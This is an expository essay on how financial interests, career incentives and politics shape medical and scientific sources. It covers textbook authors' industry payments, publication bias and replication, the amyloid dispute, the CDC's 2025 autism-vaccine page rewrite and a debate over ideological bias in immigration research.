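People who write textbooks and reviews may also have conflicts of interest. Piper, Telku and Lambert (2015), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Undisclosed Conflicts of Interest in Pharmacology Textbooks*, found that 403 textbook authors held 134 patents. Piper's later, larger study of medical textbooks included *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, perhaps the best-known textbook in medicine. KFF Health News' *‘Most Recognized Book In All Of Medicine’ Becomes Case Study* reports that *Harrison's* authors received more than $11 million from drug and device makers between 2009 and 2013. According to Smith (2018), in *The dangers of textbooks*, about half of them had received payments and about a quarter held patents. One received $560,021 in 17 months, mostly for consulting. The book disclosed none of this, and Smith notes that textbooks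 have no tradition of disclosure.

According to Ethical Psychology, Piper's team acknowledged that fees and patents do not prove that anyone's work is biased. Companies often hire people because they know a subject well, and a good textbook editor may choose them for the same reason. The researchers in these studies did not compare what paid and unpaid authors wrote. Such a comparison would be useful because a biased chapter might recommend a new drug where other experts would recommend a cheaper old one.

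Payments are also uneven. Roman, Elpern and Zampella (2019), in *Conflicts of interest among dermatology textbook authors*, found that about 40% of authors in eight textbooks had no recorded payments in 2016. The top tenth of dermatologists who received money collected 89% of the total paid to all the authors. A book's total is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular chapter's authors received. A reader who doubts a chapter's advice on a drug would learn more by looking up the chapter's authors in Open Payments, a public database of payments to American doctors.

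*Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* notes that doctors who receive money from a drug company are consistently more likely to prescribe its drugs, and that several studies designed to separate cause from correlation suggest the money is partly responsible. Writing a textbook chapter is different from prescribing, since editors and colleagues can read the result, but it would be surprising if money never affected what textbooks say.

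Official guidance can have these conflicts too. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Company and Device Manufacturer Payments to Gastroenterologists* (Nusrat, Syed and colleagues, 2018) found that 29 of 36 recent guidelines had at least one author who had received industry money. Kusterbeck reports that researchers found $14.2 million in undisclosed payments to doctors who worked on the DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Companies also pay for some of the education doctors receive after they qualify. *Leveraging Social Media to Promote Evidence-Based Continuing Medical Education* puts the industry's share of that funding in the United States at 25% in 2014.

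Sponsored reviews may be a bigger problem than sponsored trials, because one review can shape many textbooks. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* notes that reviewers funded by the soda industry were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. In Scientific American's *Many Antidepressant Studies Found Tainted by Pharma Company Influence*, John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research, says he doesn't object to companies funding most kinds of research, but thinks they should not fund the final appraisal of whether patients should take a drug.

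A dispute over sugar shows how hard it can be to judge an old payment. In 2016 Kearns and colleagues used industry documents to argue that a sugar trade group had paid Harvard nutritionists for a 1967 review that played down sugar's role in heart disease and blamed fat. The review did not disclose the money. Johns and Oppenheimer replied in 2018 that this was no conspiracy, because the nutritionists already held those views, industry funding was common in their field, and journals did not yet expect authors to disclose it. This is a good reason not to accuse the nutritionists of selling their opinions. But a sponsor engaged in industrial selection would look for people who already agreed with it, so the industry's money may still have changed which opinions doctors heard most.

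### Paid doctors and influencers

Social media posts cost less than clinical trials and do not go through peer review. *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five tests that companies market to healthy people, including full-body scans and a blood test for many cancers. Such tests can lead to overdiagnosis, in which a healthy person is diagnosed with a condition that would never have harmed them. Of the posts, 87% mentioned benefits, 15% mentioned harms and 6% mentioned overdiagnosis or overuse. In 68% of cases the account holder had a clear financial interest, such as selling the test or offering a discount code.

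The odds that a post mentioned a harm were about a quarter as high if the account had a financial interest. Given the totals, this implies that roughly 8 or 9% of posts from accounts with a financial interest mentioned a harm, compared with about 28% of the rest. Similarly, about 92% of posts from accounts with a financial interest were promotional in tone, compared with about 66% of the rest. Posts by doctors were more likely to mention harms than those by other individuals. The study does not show that money changed anyone's opinion, because people who already liked a test may have been more likely to sell it. The researchers also chose tests they had reason to worry about, so the figures do not apply to medical posts in general.

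In *Industry payments to physicians endorsing drugs and devices*, Persaud, Al Hadidi and colleagues (2024) searched X for doctors who had endorsed a product in 2022 and found 28. The Hospitalist reports that 26 of them had received money from the product's manufacturer, and that nine did not disclose that their posts were sponsored. Half had published no research related to the product. A doctor's title on such a post is weaker evidence of expertise than it seems, because the company may have chosen someone with little special knowledge of the product.

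Not every payment makes a visible difference. Loh, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Industry Payments and Sentiments Toward Robotic Surgery Among US Physicians*, used software to score how positive 268 doctors were about robotic surgery in their posts. Doctors who had received money from the leading manufacturer were no more positive on average than those who had not. Among 32 doctors who had posted both before and after their first payment, the quarter who received the most became more positive, but that was only eight people. The software also measures opinion crudely. It gave a negative score to a post about removing a tumour with a robot, apparently because the surgeon had said the tumour was in a "tough spot".

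Small payments are common. *Ask a Doctor a Question* cites a study in which 57% of American doctors had received industry money over ten years, with a median of $48. A reader who distrusted every doctor with any payment on record would distrust most doctors. *Physicians Posting About Devices May Have Undisclosed Financial Conflicts* says that some conflicts are unavoidable and may even be useful, because doctors who work with manufacturers can help them develop better devices.

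### How far to discount an interested source

Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a conflict of interest if the reader can estimate how the source would behave. Suppose a company's spokesman has a 0.95 probability of saying that its drug works if it does and a 0.80 probability of saying so if it does not, and otherwise says that it does not work. If he says that the drug works, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, and a reader who started at even odds should be only 54% confident that it does. If he says that it does not work, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.20, or 1/4, and the same reader should be 80% confident that it does not.

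Statements against a source's interest therefore deserve more weight than statements that serve it. Winkle's warning about deadly side effects is an example, since he had built his reputation on the drugs' benefits and was taking money from their makers. But such statements are rare. The spokesman in the example would make one only 12.5% of the time. The reader also has to identify the interest correctly. A tobacco-funded study showing that asbestos causes cancer is not a statement against interest, even though its findings are bad news for the asbestos industry.

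When a company's spokesman says its drug works, the statement is still evidence that it does, however weak. Some people wrongly treat a company's claim as a sign that the opposite is true.

A favourable report is weaker evidence when the source almost always gives one. If a sponsor runs trials of 100 drugs and reports success for 92, at most 50 of those 92 reports (54%) can be correct if only 50 of the drugs work, and at most 80 (87%) if 80 work. A high success rate is therefore less suspicious when companies had good reasons to expect success before they paid for a large trial.

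### Whether disclosure helps

Readers can allow for a financial interest only if they know about it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, says that a report should name the funders and describe their role in the design, conduct, analysis and writing. Describing their role is more useful than only listing their names, because a company that only supplied the pills had fewer chances to influence the result than one that analysed the data.

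Many researchers do not disclose industry ties that they are supposed to. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 42% of the papers about social media that declared no competing interests had industry ties within the journal's disclosure period. Since 49% of all the papers had such ties, a declaration of no competing interests should barely change a reader's estimate of whether a paper has them. Readers cannot rely on public records either. When the researchers checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors against public funding data, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the data.

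Disclosure does affect readers who see it. In a 2012 experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues, American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials with the stated funding assigned at random. They had less confidence in a trial, and were less willing to prescribe the drug, when the summary named a drug company as the funder. They discounted rigorous trials as well as weak ones. If the main problem is missing results, some discount makes sense even for a rigorous trial, because other trials of the same drug may have gone unpublished. But the discount should be smaller for a very large trial that many people knew about from the start, since the company would have found it hard to hide a bad result.

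Disclosing a financial interest can also make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore reported an experiment in 2005 in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The experiment differs greatly from a doctor's office, where reputation and professional rules may restrain an adviser. Still, disclosing an interest does not necessarily make a source more careful.

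Registering trials in advance does more to address withheld results, because it leaves a public record of trials that never reach a journal. From 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish trials not registered beforehand. Oostrom found that a manufacturer's sponsorship affected reported results less after that date, and less in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Other standards were changing at the same time, so registration may not be the only cause. Registration also does not force anyone to publish. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data. But a reader who finds three favourable trials in print and ten more in the register knows to ask what happened to the other ten.

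## How careers in research affect what sources say

Researchers who take no money from companies still need jobs, grants and promotions. They get these mainly by publishing, and others in their field usually decide which papers and grant applications succeed. A striking result is easier to publish than a null result, where a study finds no effect. It is also easier to win over reviewers by building on their work than by arguing that they are mistaken. These pressures can lead a field to a false consensus even if everyone in it is honest and no outsider cares about the answer.

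### How many positive findings should be true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the share of positive (statistically significant) findings that are true:

share that are true = (1 − b)R / ((1 − b)R + a)

R is the number of true hypotheses a field tests divided by the number of false ones. The term a is the chance that a study of a false hypothesis gives a positive result, usually 0.05. The term b is the chance that a study misses a real effect, so the study's power, or its chance of detecting a real effect, is 1 − b.

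Suppose a field tests 100 true hypotheses and 1,000 false ones, so that R, the ratio of true to false, is 0.1. With 80% power, it will get 80 true positives and 50 false ones, so 62% of the positive findings will be true. With 20% power, which is common in small studies, it will get 20 true positives and still 50 false ones, so 29% will be true.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, points out that, by Bayes' rule, the odds that a positive result is true are the prior odds, R, times the likelihood ratio, (1 − b)/a. This ratio is the study's power divided by its significance threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, it is 16 for a study with 80% power and 4 for one with 20% power, so a positive result from the second study is much weaker evidence, although both results passed the same significance test.

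Ioannidis then adds a term for bias, u, which is the share of analyses that should not have produced a positive finding but that researchers report as positive anyway. This can happen without fraud, for example when a researcher tries several reasonable ways of analysing the data and reports the one that worked. If u is 0.10, the 1,000 false hypotheses will produce 145 positive findings instead of 50. The share of positive findings that are true falls from 62% to 36% at 80% power, and from 29% to 16% at 20% power. Ioannidis suggests that many university studies may exist only to qualify their authors for promotion or tenure, and that commitment to a theory can distort results much as money can.

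Publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than null ones, misleads readers more when several teams test the same idea. Suppose ten teams test each of 1,100 hypotheses, 100 of them true, with 80% power and no other bias, and readers hear only about the positive results. Nearly all the true hypotheses will have at least one positive result, but so will about 401 of the 1,000 false ones. Only 20% of the hypotheses with a published positive result will be true. As with a drug company's unpublished trials, readers would rarely be fooled if they could see all ten results.

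Ioannidis also wrote that "it can be proven that most claimed research findings are false". Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false findings are more common than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular. They objected that the model weakens every study so much that none can provide strong evidence. For example, if the bias term u is 0.10, even a study with no chance errors would leave a hypothesis from this field with a 50% chance of being true, because bias alone would produce 100 false findings alongside the 100 true ones. Ioannidis replied that most findings from research other than large studies and randomised trials are probably false even without bias. That depends on R, and according to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022), other critics think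 Ioannidis assumed too few true hypotheses. The formula is sound, but nobody can use it to show that most findings are false without knowing what numbers to put in it.

### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

Repeating studies is a more direct way to find out. It also makes a true finding much more credible, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) pointed out in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. In the example with 80% power and no bias, a second positive result from an independent study would raise the chance that the hypothesis is true from 62% to 96%.

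The newest large project, SCORE, examined social and behavioural research published from 2009 to 2018. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers against data the original researchers had not used. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 49% of the papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the typical effect went from explaining about 6% of the variation in an outcome to about 1%.

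About half of these findings failed to replicate, but a true finding can fail to replicate because of bad luck or because the replication's participants or setting differed in a way that mattered. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) combined each original result with its replication and accounted for most of the originals having been significant. Across 211 pairs, the average probability that there was no effect was 27.5%. The evidence for no effect was strong in 21% of pairs, and in another 23% the evidence did not clearly favour any effect size. The method uses only four possible effect sizes, so it may count some very small effects as zero.

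Ioannidis's title therefore seems too pessimistic about these papers, although they came from well-known journals and he was writing mainly about medicine. Most of the effects probably exist but are much smaller than the original papers reported. Publication bias can exaggerate effects in this way even when there are no false positives. In a study of 100 people, a correlation must be about 0.20 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, about one such study in six will find a significant positive result, and all of those will report roughly double the true value or more. If only those studies are published, a textbook author who relies on them will overestimate the effect by as much.

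The SCORE papers show clear signs of publication bias. About 90% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were significant. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would give significant results only 80% of the time.

Brodeur and colleagues (2026) also tested whether results depend on how researchers analyse the data. Their paper, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, covers 110 recent articles from journals that require authors to share their data and code. They could reproduce about 85% of the published results. When they made other reasonable choices in the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Many more of the published results fell just past the threshold for significance than just short of it, which suggests that authors or journals favoured those that passed. The reanalyses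 showed no such pattern. These checks mostly used the original data, so they could not reveal whether a result was a fluke of the sample.

Replication rates have been lower in some fields. In *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (2025), 28% of the studies replicated. The New York Times (2026) reports rates of 39% for an earlier psychology project and under half for one in cancer biology.

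People can often predict which findings will replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups of forecasters in SCORE did so with success rates of 76% and 78% on their best measures. Someone who asks researchers in private which findings they trust may therefore learn something the journals do not show.

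### How poor methods spread through hiring

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, reviewed 60 years of behavioural research and found that its statistical power had not improved. Average power to detect a small effect was about 24%. They doubt that ignorance explains this, since methodologists had complained about small studies for decades, and they built a computer model to show how career incentives could keep poor methods going.

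The model contains a population of laboratories that test hypotheses, most of them false. A laboratory that puts more effort into each study gets fewer false positives but finishes fewer studies. Laboratories gain credit by publishing, and positive results are easier to publish. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a successful one produces a new laboratory that copies its methods with small random changes. Over the generations, effort falls and false findings increase, because laboratories that put in less effort publish more and are therefore copied more. This happens even though no laboratory cheats or decides to lower its standards.

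Careless research can spread quickly through a field. Suppose 10% of laboratories are careless, and that they publish twice as much as careful ones and place twice as many students in jobs. The odds that a laboratory is careless will double each generation, from 1:9 to 32:9 after five generations, when 78% of laboratories will be careless. Companies can shift a field in a similar way by funding researchers whose methods suit them, but carelessness can spread without anyone wanting a particular answer.

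In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories could also repeat one another's studies. A laboratory lost credit when another failed to replicate its findings, but this did not stop the decline. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023) rebuilt the model without the original authors' help. In a 2023 correction, Smaldino and McElreath explained that a coding error had prevented laboratories from changing how often they replicated others' work, but said that their original conclusions still held.

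The model shows that selection could preserve poor methods, but not that it has done so in any particular field. Real hiring committees can read a candidate's papers as well as count them. Journals can also change their requirements for publication. In the journals that Brodeur and colleagues studied, the share of articles with data and code attached rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023, and much of the improvement came within a year of a journal appointing a data editor. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) suggests awarding some grants at random among proposals that meet a standard of rigour, so that a long publication list counts for less.

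### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Researchers may also avoid questioning the leaders of their field. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins out because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using data on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research.

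Azoulay and colleagues used software to find papers on the same topics as the recent work of each star scientist who had died, and so identified 3,076 narrow subfields. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive. After a star died, the star's former collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more, by 8.6% on average in a 2015 version of the paper. The extra papers came mostly from newcomers to the subfield, not from the star's established rivals, and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

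The stars do not seem to have kept newcomers out by controlling grants. Fewer than 1% of them sat on a review panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. But fewer newcomers arrived if the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

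Citations show that other researchers found the new work useful, but the study doesn't show that the stars were wrong. A subfield can benefit from new questions even if all its old answers were correct. The effect is also fairly small. A subfield that would have had 100 papers by non-collaborators would have about 109. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. Deference to a star may therefore delay ordinary new work more than it protects a theory against overwhelming evidence.

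### The dispute over amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

Critics say something worse happened in Alzheimer's research. In people with the disease, a protein fragment called amyloid beta forms clumps in the brain. According to the amyloid theory, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, this build-up starts the disease and causes the other damage. Genetics provides some of the best evidence for the theory. Some rare mutations that affect amyloid production cause Alzheimer's in middle age, while another that reduces production seems to protect people.

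In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT on interviews with more than two dozen scientists who favoured explanations of Alzheimer's disease other than the amyloid theory. They said believers in the theory had made it hard for them to publish, win grants and get tenure. Rejected applicants in any field may blame the reviewers, so these accounts do not prove that the rejected work was good. But in 2022, projects that mentioned amyloid received about half of the NIH's funding for Alzheimer's research.

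By then, several drugs aimed at amyloid had failed to slow the disease. Defenders of the theory said the drugs had removed too little amyloid or patients had received them too late. This was plausible, but such a reply can protect a theory indefinitely unless its defenders say what result would change their minds. In 2024 *Nature* retracted a well-known 2006 paper on one form of the protein because of manipulated images. The retraction damaged the field's reputation more than the theory, since the genetic evidence did not depend on that paper.

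Defenders now point to two drugs that remove much more amyloid. In a trial of lecanemab with 1,795 patients, published in 2022, patients on the drug declined by 1.21 points over 18 months on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points for those on placebo. That is 27% slower, or a delay of about five months. In a 2023 trial of donanemab with 1,736 patients, decline on the same scale was about 29% slower. Critics reply that patients may not notice such a small difference. They add that the drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, which may have revealed to some patients that they were on the drug. The drugs' makers paid for both trials.

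These results are still much more likely if amyloid contributes to the disease than if it is a harmless by-product, so they should make a reader more confident in at least a modest version of the theory. They give weaker support to the claim that amyloid causes most of the decline, because patients kept getting worse after the drugs had removed much of the amyloid. Defenders can say that treatment should start earlier, and trials in people without symptoms can test this.

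The theory could be partly right even if its supporters treated dissenters unfairly. If doubters found it harder to stay in the field, the number of experts who accepted the theory before these trials was weaker evidence for it than it seemed. The trials do not have this problem, because patients' outcomes did not depend on which researchers had tenure. Unfair treatment of dissenters may also have delayed research on other causes, and the success of an amyloid drug cannot show how much harm any delay did.

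### When ambition protects a consensus

Careers also reward people for proving others wrong. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a field may do better if its members want credit than if each only wants to work on the theory most likely to be true. In the second case they might all choose the same theory. Someone who wants credit has a reason to try a less popular one, because fewer people will share the credit if it succeeds.

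Suppose 100 researchers choose between one theory with an 80% chance of being right and another with a 20% chance, and those who back the right theory share the credit equally. If 80 work on the favourite and 20 on its rival, each can expect the same credit (0.8/80 = 0.2/20) and nobody gains by switching. If hostile reviewers halve the chance that the rival's supporters get credit for being right, the number working on it falls to about 11, so hostility reduces dissent in this example but does not end it.

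Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that science is right to give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, since making the same discovery again adds little. This rule gives young researchers little reason to confirm what everyone already believes, and a strong reason to overturn it if they can. Ioannidis likewise notes that refuting a claim from a prestigious journal can be attractive. But the rule also encourages researchers to rush, and it offers little reward for carefully repeating a study and getting the same result.

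A consensus that has survived serious attempts to overturn it deserves more trust. But its survival is weak evidence that it is true if a false consensus would probably have survived too, and the same applies to old claims in textbooks.

Researchers are most likely to overturn a false consensus when a test is quick and affordable and people outside the dominant group can judge the result. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who were not leaders of the field, proposed that a bacterium was responsible. Other doctors could check by giving patients antibiotics and seeing whether their ulcers came back within a year or so. In 1994 an NIH panel recommended antibiotics, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize. Someone who doubts the amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease faces a much harder task, because testing a rival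 treatment can take well over a thousand patients, several years and a company willing to pay.

The claim also has to be important enough that refuting it would make a researcher's reputation. Few careers depend on showing that a minor finding in social psychology is wrong, and SCORE could test such findings on a large scale only because an American defence research agency paid for it. If hundreds of laboratories rely on a claim in their daily work, many people have the means and motive to find out if it is false. A finding that appears in a single paper and one line of a textbook may have survived only because nobody tried to repeat it.

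## How politics affects what sources say

A government can order an agency to rewrite its advice even if its scientists disagree. Politics can also affect research without any orders, if most people in a field share political views and are less critical of results that fit those views. An order is easier for an outsider to notice because the advice changes suddenly, whereas shared views may have shaped a field for decades without any visible change.

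### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the main public health agency of the United States. A copy of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page saved in August 2025 begins by saying that studies have shown "no link" between vaccines and autism. It cites a 2013 CDC study that found that children with and without autism had received the same total amount of antigens (the substances that trigger an immune response) from vaccines. It also mentions nine studies that found no link between autism and thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury.

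On 19 November 2025 the CDC replaced nearly all of this. In the new version of its *Autism and Vaccines* page, the agency wrote that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It added that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed with an asterisk. According to a note at the bottom of the page, the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

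Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had founded an anti-vaccine group, needed the vote of Bill Cassidy, the committee chair, to become health secretary. Cassidy is a Republican senator and a doctor. According to KFF Health News' *What To Know About the CDC’s Baseless New Guidance on Autism*, he voted for Kennedy after getting a promise that the CDC would not remove its statements that vaccines do not cause autism.

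Kennedy told the New York Times that he had personally ordered the change to the CDC website's language on autism, as Swenson (2025) reported for the Associated Press. He did so because he believes nobody has fully proved vaccines safe, according to KSL's *Kennedy says he told CDC to change website's language on autism*. Current and former staff told KFF Health News that nobody had consulted the CDC's developmental disability team. Debra Houry, the agency's chief medical officer until August 2025, said its scientists had no part in the decision (CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*).

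Medical societies objected at once. The American Medical Association (AMA) said that decades of studies show no link, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America called the change "reckless and harmful". The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering 5.6 million people in seven countries.

The sentence about what studies have not ruled out is true in a sense, but the same could be said of almost anything. Suppose researchers compare 100,000 vaccinated children with 100,000 similar unvaccinated children and find autism in 2% of each group. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.12 percentage points, so the study is strong evidence against any effect that would raise the rate from 2% to much more than 2.12%. No study of that size could rule out a smaller effect. Since someone could say "not ruled out" whether or not vaccines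 cause autism, the phrase should hardly change how likely a reader thinks it is that they do.

The new page is more specific elsewhere, quoting official reviews from 1991 to 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The old page's blanket statement went further than those reviews. But a lack of studies on one vaccine is not evidence that it does harm, and the new page also states that reviewers found strong evidence against a link for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which people have worried about most.

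The new page also shares evidence selectively. It mentions a large Danish study that found no increased risk from aluminium in vaccines, then picks out one result from the study's supplement, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium among children born in certain years. As with repeated tests of the same trials, testing enough subgroups will produce some statistically significant results by chance.

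### Whom Americans would believe

A few days after the change, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,006 American adults. It asked whose advice they would be more likely to accept if the CDC and the AMA disagreed about a vaccine's safety.

| Group | AMA | CDC | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 35% | 16% | 21% |
| Democrats | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| Independents and others | 31% | 18% | 23% |
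| Republicans | 31% | 13% | 32% |

Most of the rest were not sure. Republicans preferred the AMA by more than two to one, even though a Republican administration ran the CDC. Adults under 30 were the only age group that did not clearly prefer the AMA.

In the same survey, only 20% of respondents correctly chose the new statement about autism as the one then on the CDC's website, while 19% chose the old one and half were not sure. The heading with the asterisk may have confused some people, but many had probably not heard about the change. Someone who still trusts the CDC because of its record may not know that the CDC has replaced the page that record was based on.

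### Where the page stands now

The CDC edited the page again in July 2026, when the administration needed Cassidy's support for Erica Schwartz, its nominee to run the agency. At her hearing, Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether she would take the page down (ABC News' *Dr. Erica Schwartz faces questions about vaccines at CDC director confirmation hearing* (2026)). The following week, the agency replaced the note about the agreement with one saying that nobody yet knows what ultimately causes autism. Cassidy then backed Schwartz, describing the new note as a "sign of good faith". Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that the rest of the page stayed the same, and CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* describes the update as minor.

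The CDC page still cited a 2010 study linking the hepatitis B vaccine to autism in boys, although the publisher had retracted the study in May after a statistical reviewer found that the data did not support its conclusion (NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*). If the agency's scientists had controlled the page, they would have had good reason to remove the citation.

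### When the process changes but the name does not

The CDC's track record was a good reason to trust its web pages only because of how the agency used to produce them. Specialists read the studies, colleagues checked the wording, and officials mostly left the result alone. An official who bypasses those people can still publish under the CDC's name and at the same web address, but the agency's past accuracy is then little reason to trust the new page.

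Even a moderate chance that a source is under political control can make it much weaker evidence. Suppose that without political control, an agency would assert a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.05, a likelihood ratio of 18. Under political control, it would assert whatever the official wanted with probability 0.9, true or not, a ratio of 1. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that a page is under political control should expect it to assert a false claim with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.305. The probability for a true claim is still 0.9, so the ratio falls from 18 to about 3. A reader who starts at even odds should then be 75% confident in what the page asserts, rather than 95%.

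How far to discount the CDC's other pages therefore depends on how likely officials are to have interfered with them. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), researchers disagreed about how far to trust the agency. Maureen Durkin thought most of its other information on autism was still accurate. David Mandell said people could no longer trust what it tells the public, although good scientists still worked there. Eric Fombonne would accept new CDC findings only if the agency published its plan of analysis in advance and released all the data and code. Fombonne's condition is the most useful for other researchers because they can apply it without guessing who is in charge, but few parents could use it.

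A reader without such training can still ask what happened just before a source changed its position. If a large new study had come out, the change might reflect the evidence. The CDC reversed its position nine months after Kennedy took office, relying mostly on years-old reviews. A reader can compare a page with an archived copy in a few minutes, which can reveal a change that the current page does not mention.

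The same caution applies to changes in the other direction. Cassidy's bargaining produced a slightly different footnote but no new information about vaccines. If a later health secretary simply ordered the old wording back, that would not be evidence either. Readers would have better reason to trust the page once they knew the agency's scientists were writing it again.

A government can also control who counts as an expert. In 1948 the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his views. Geneticists lost their jobs, and for years Soviet students learned from textbooks that left out or attacked genetics. A reader in Moscow who compared several Soviet textbooks would have found that they agreed, and would have needed a foreign one to see the problem. For the same reason, vaccine studies from other countries are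 especially useful to an American who suspects that their government, under either party, has pressured scientists.

### Whether researchers' politics change their results

In some fields, most researchers share a political outlook. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) linked salary and voter records at 33 American state universities and found that faculty were more likely than the public to be Democrats, especially in the humanities and social sciences. Neither academics' party affiliation nor their political posts show that their research is biased. One way to test for bias would be to give researchers with different politics the same data and see whether they get different answers.

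In an experiment, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke gave 71 teams, a total of 158 researchers, the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before they began, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, whose results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In their first paper, the organisers concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences.

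Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the results and disagreed. They classed 31 teams as favouring immigration and 9 as opposing it. On average, the teams favouring immigration found that it slightly increased support for social programmes, while the teams opposing it found a slight decrease. The gap was small until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, experience and skills. After that, it was large enough to move a typical result from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all results.

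They traced about two thirds of the adjusted gap to combinations of five choices, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration by foreign-born residents or yearly arrivals. They argue that the first paper missed the pattern because it compared teams that had made similar choices. If politics affects results through those choices, such a comparison hides the effect. Similarly, a study of whether rich parents help children get into university would miss some of that help if it compared only children with the same grades, because rich parents can pay for tutors who raise grades.

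This can happen without anyone cheating. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers who find an appealing result may stop looking for alternatives. Other participants reviewed the methods without seeing the results, and on average they gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side than to moderate teams.

The raw figures are less striking than the adjusted ones. Among models from teams opposed to immigration, 11.9% showed a significant negative effect and 3.7% a significant positive one. For teams in favour, the figures were 2.8% and 5.9%. If immigration had no effect, the test would produce about 5% in each direction by chance, so only the 11.9% stands out, and it comes from nine teams. It is also unclear which result supporters of immigration should want. A commenter on Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* points out that some libertarians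 favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for social programmes.

### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. The adjustment for disciplines compares teams within the same category. Borjas and Breznau's categories effectively left out four teams because, according to Stats and Society, each was the only team in its category. The four had produced 80 results that went against the theory of political bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the categories to include these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they measured and weighted the results as the first paper had done.

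Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the criticism requires them to correct their conclusions. They had already described their evidence as exploratory and admitted that the effect could be anywhere from small to large.

Both sides tried many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient 10% threshold. Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of 84 models, and the exceptions were the original model and two close variants. These proportions mostly reflect which models each side thought worth including. In *Reply to Auspurg* (2025), part of a separate debate, Ganslmeier and Vlandas note that researchers often disagree about which models are justified, so restricting the analysis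 to "justified" ones does not settle such questions.

For a reader who cannot judge the coding, this experiment is weak evidence of political bias, because a result that depends on how one classifies four of 71 teams could easily be luck. The experiment is also weak evidence against bias, because with only nine teams on one side it could have missed a moderate effect.

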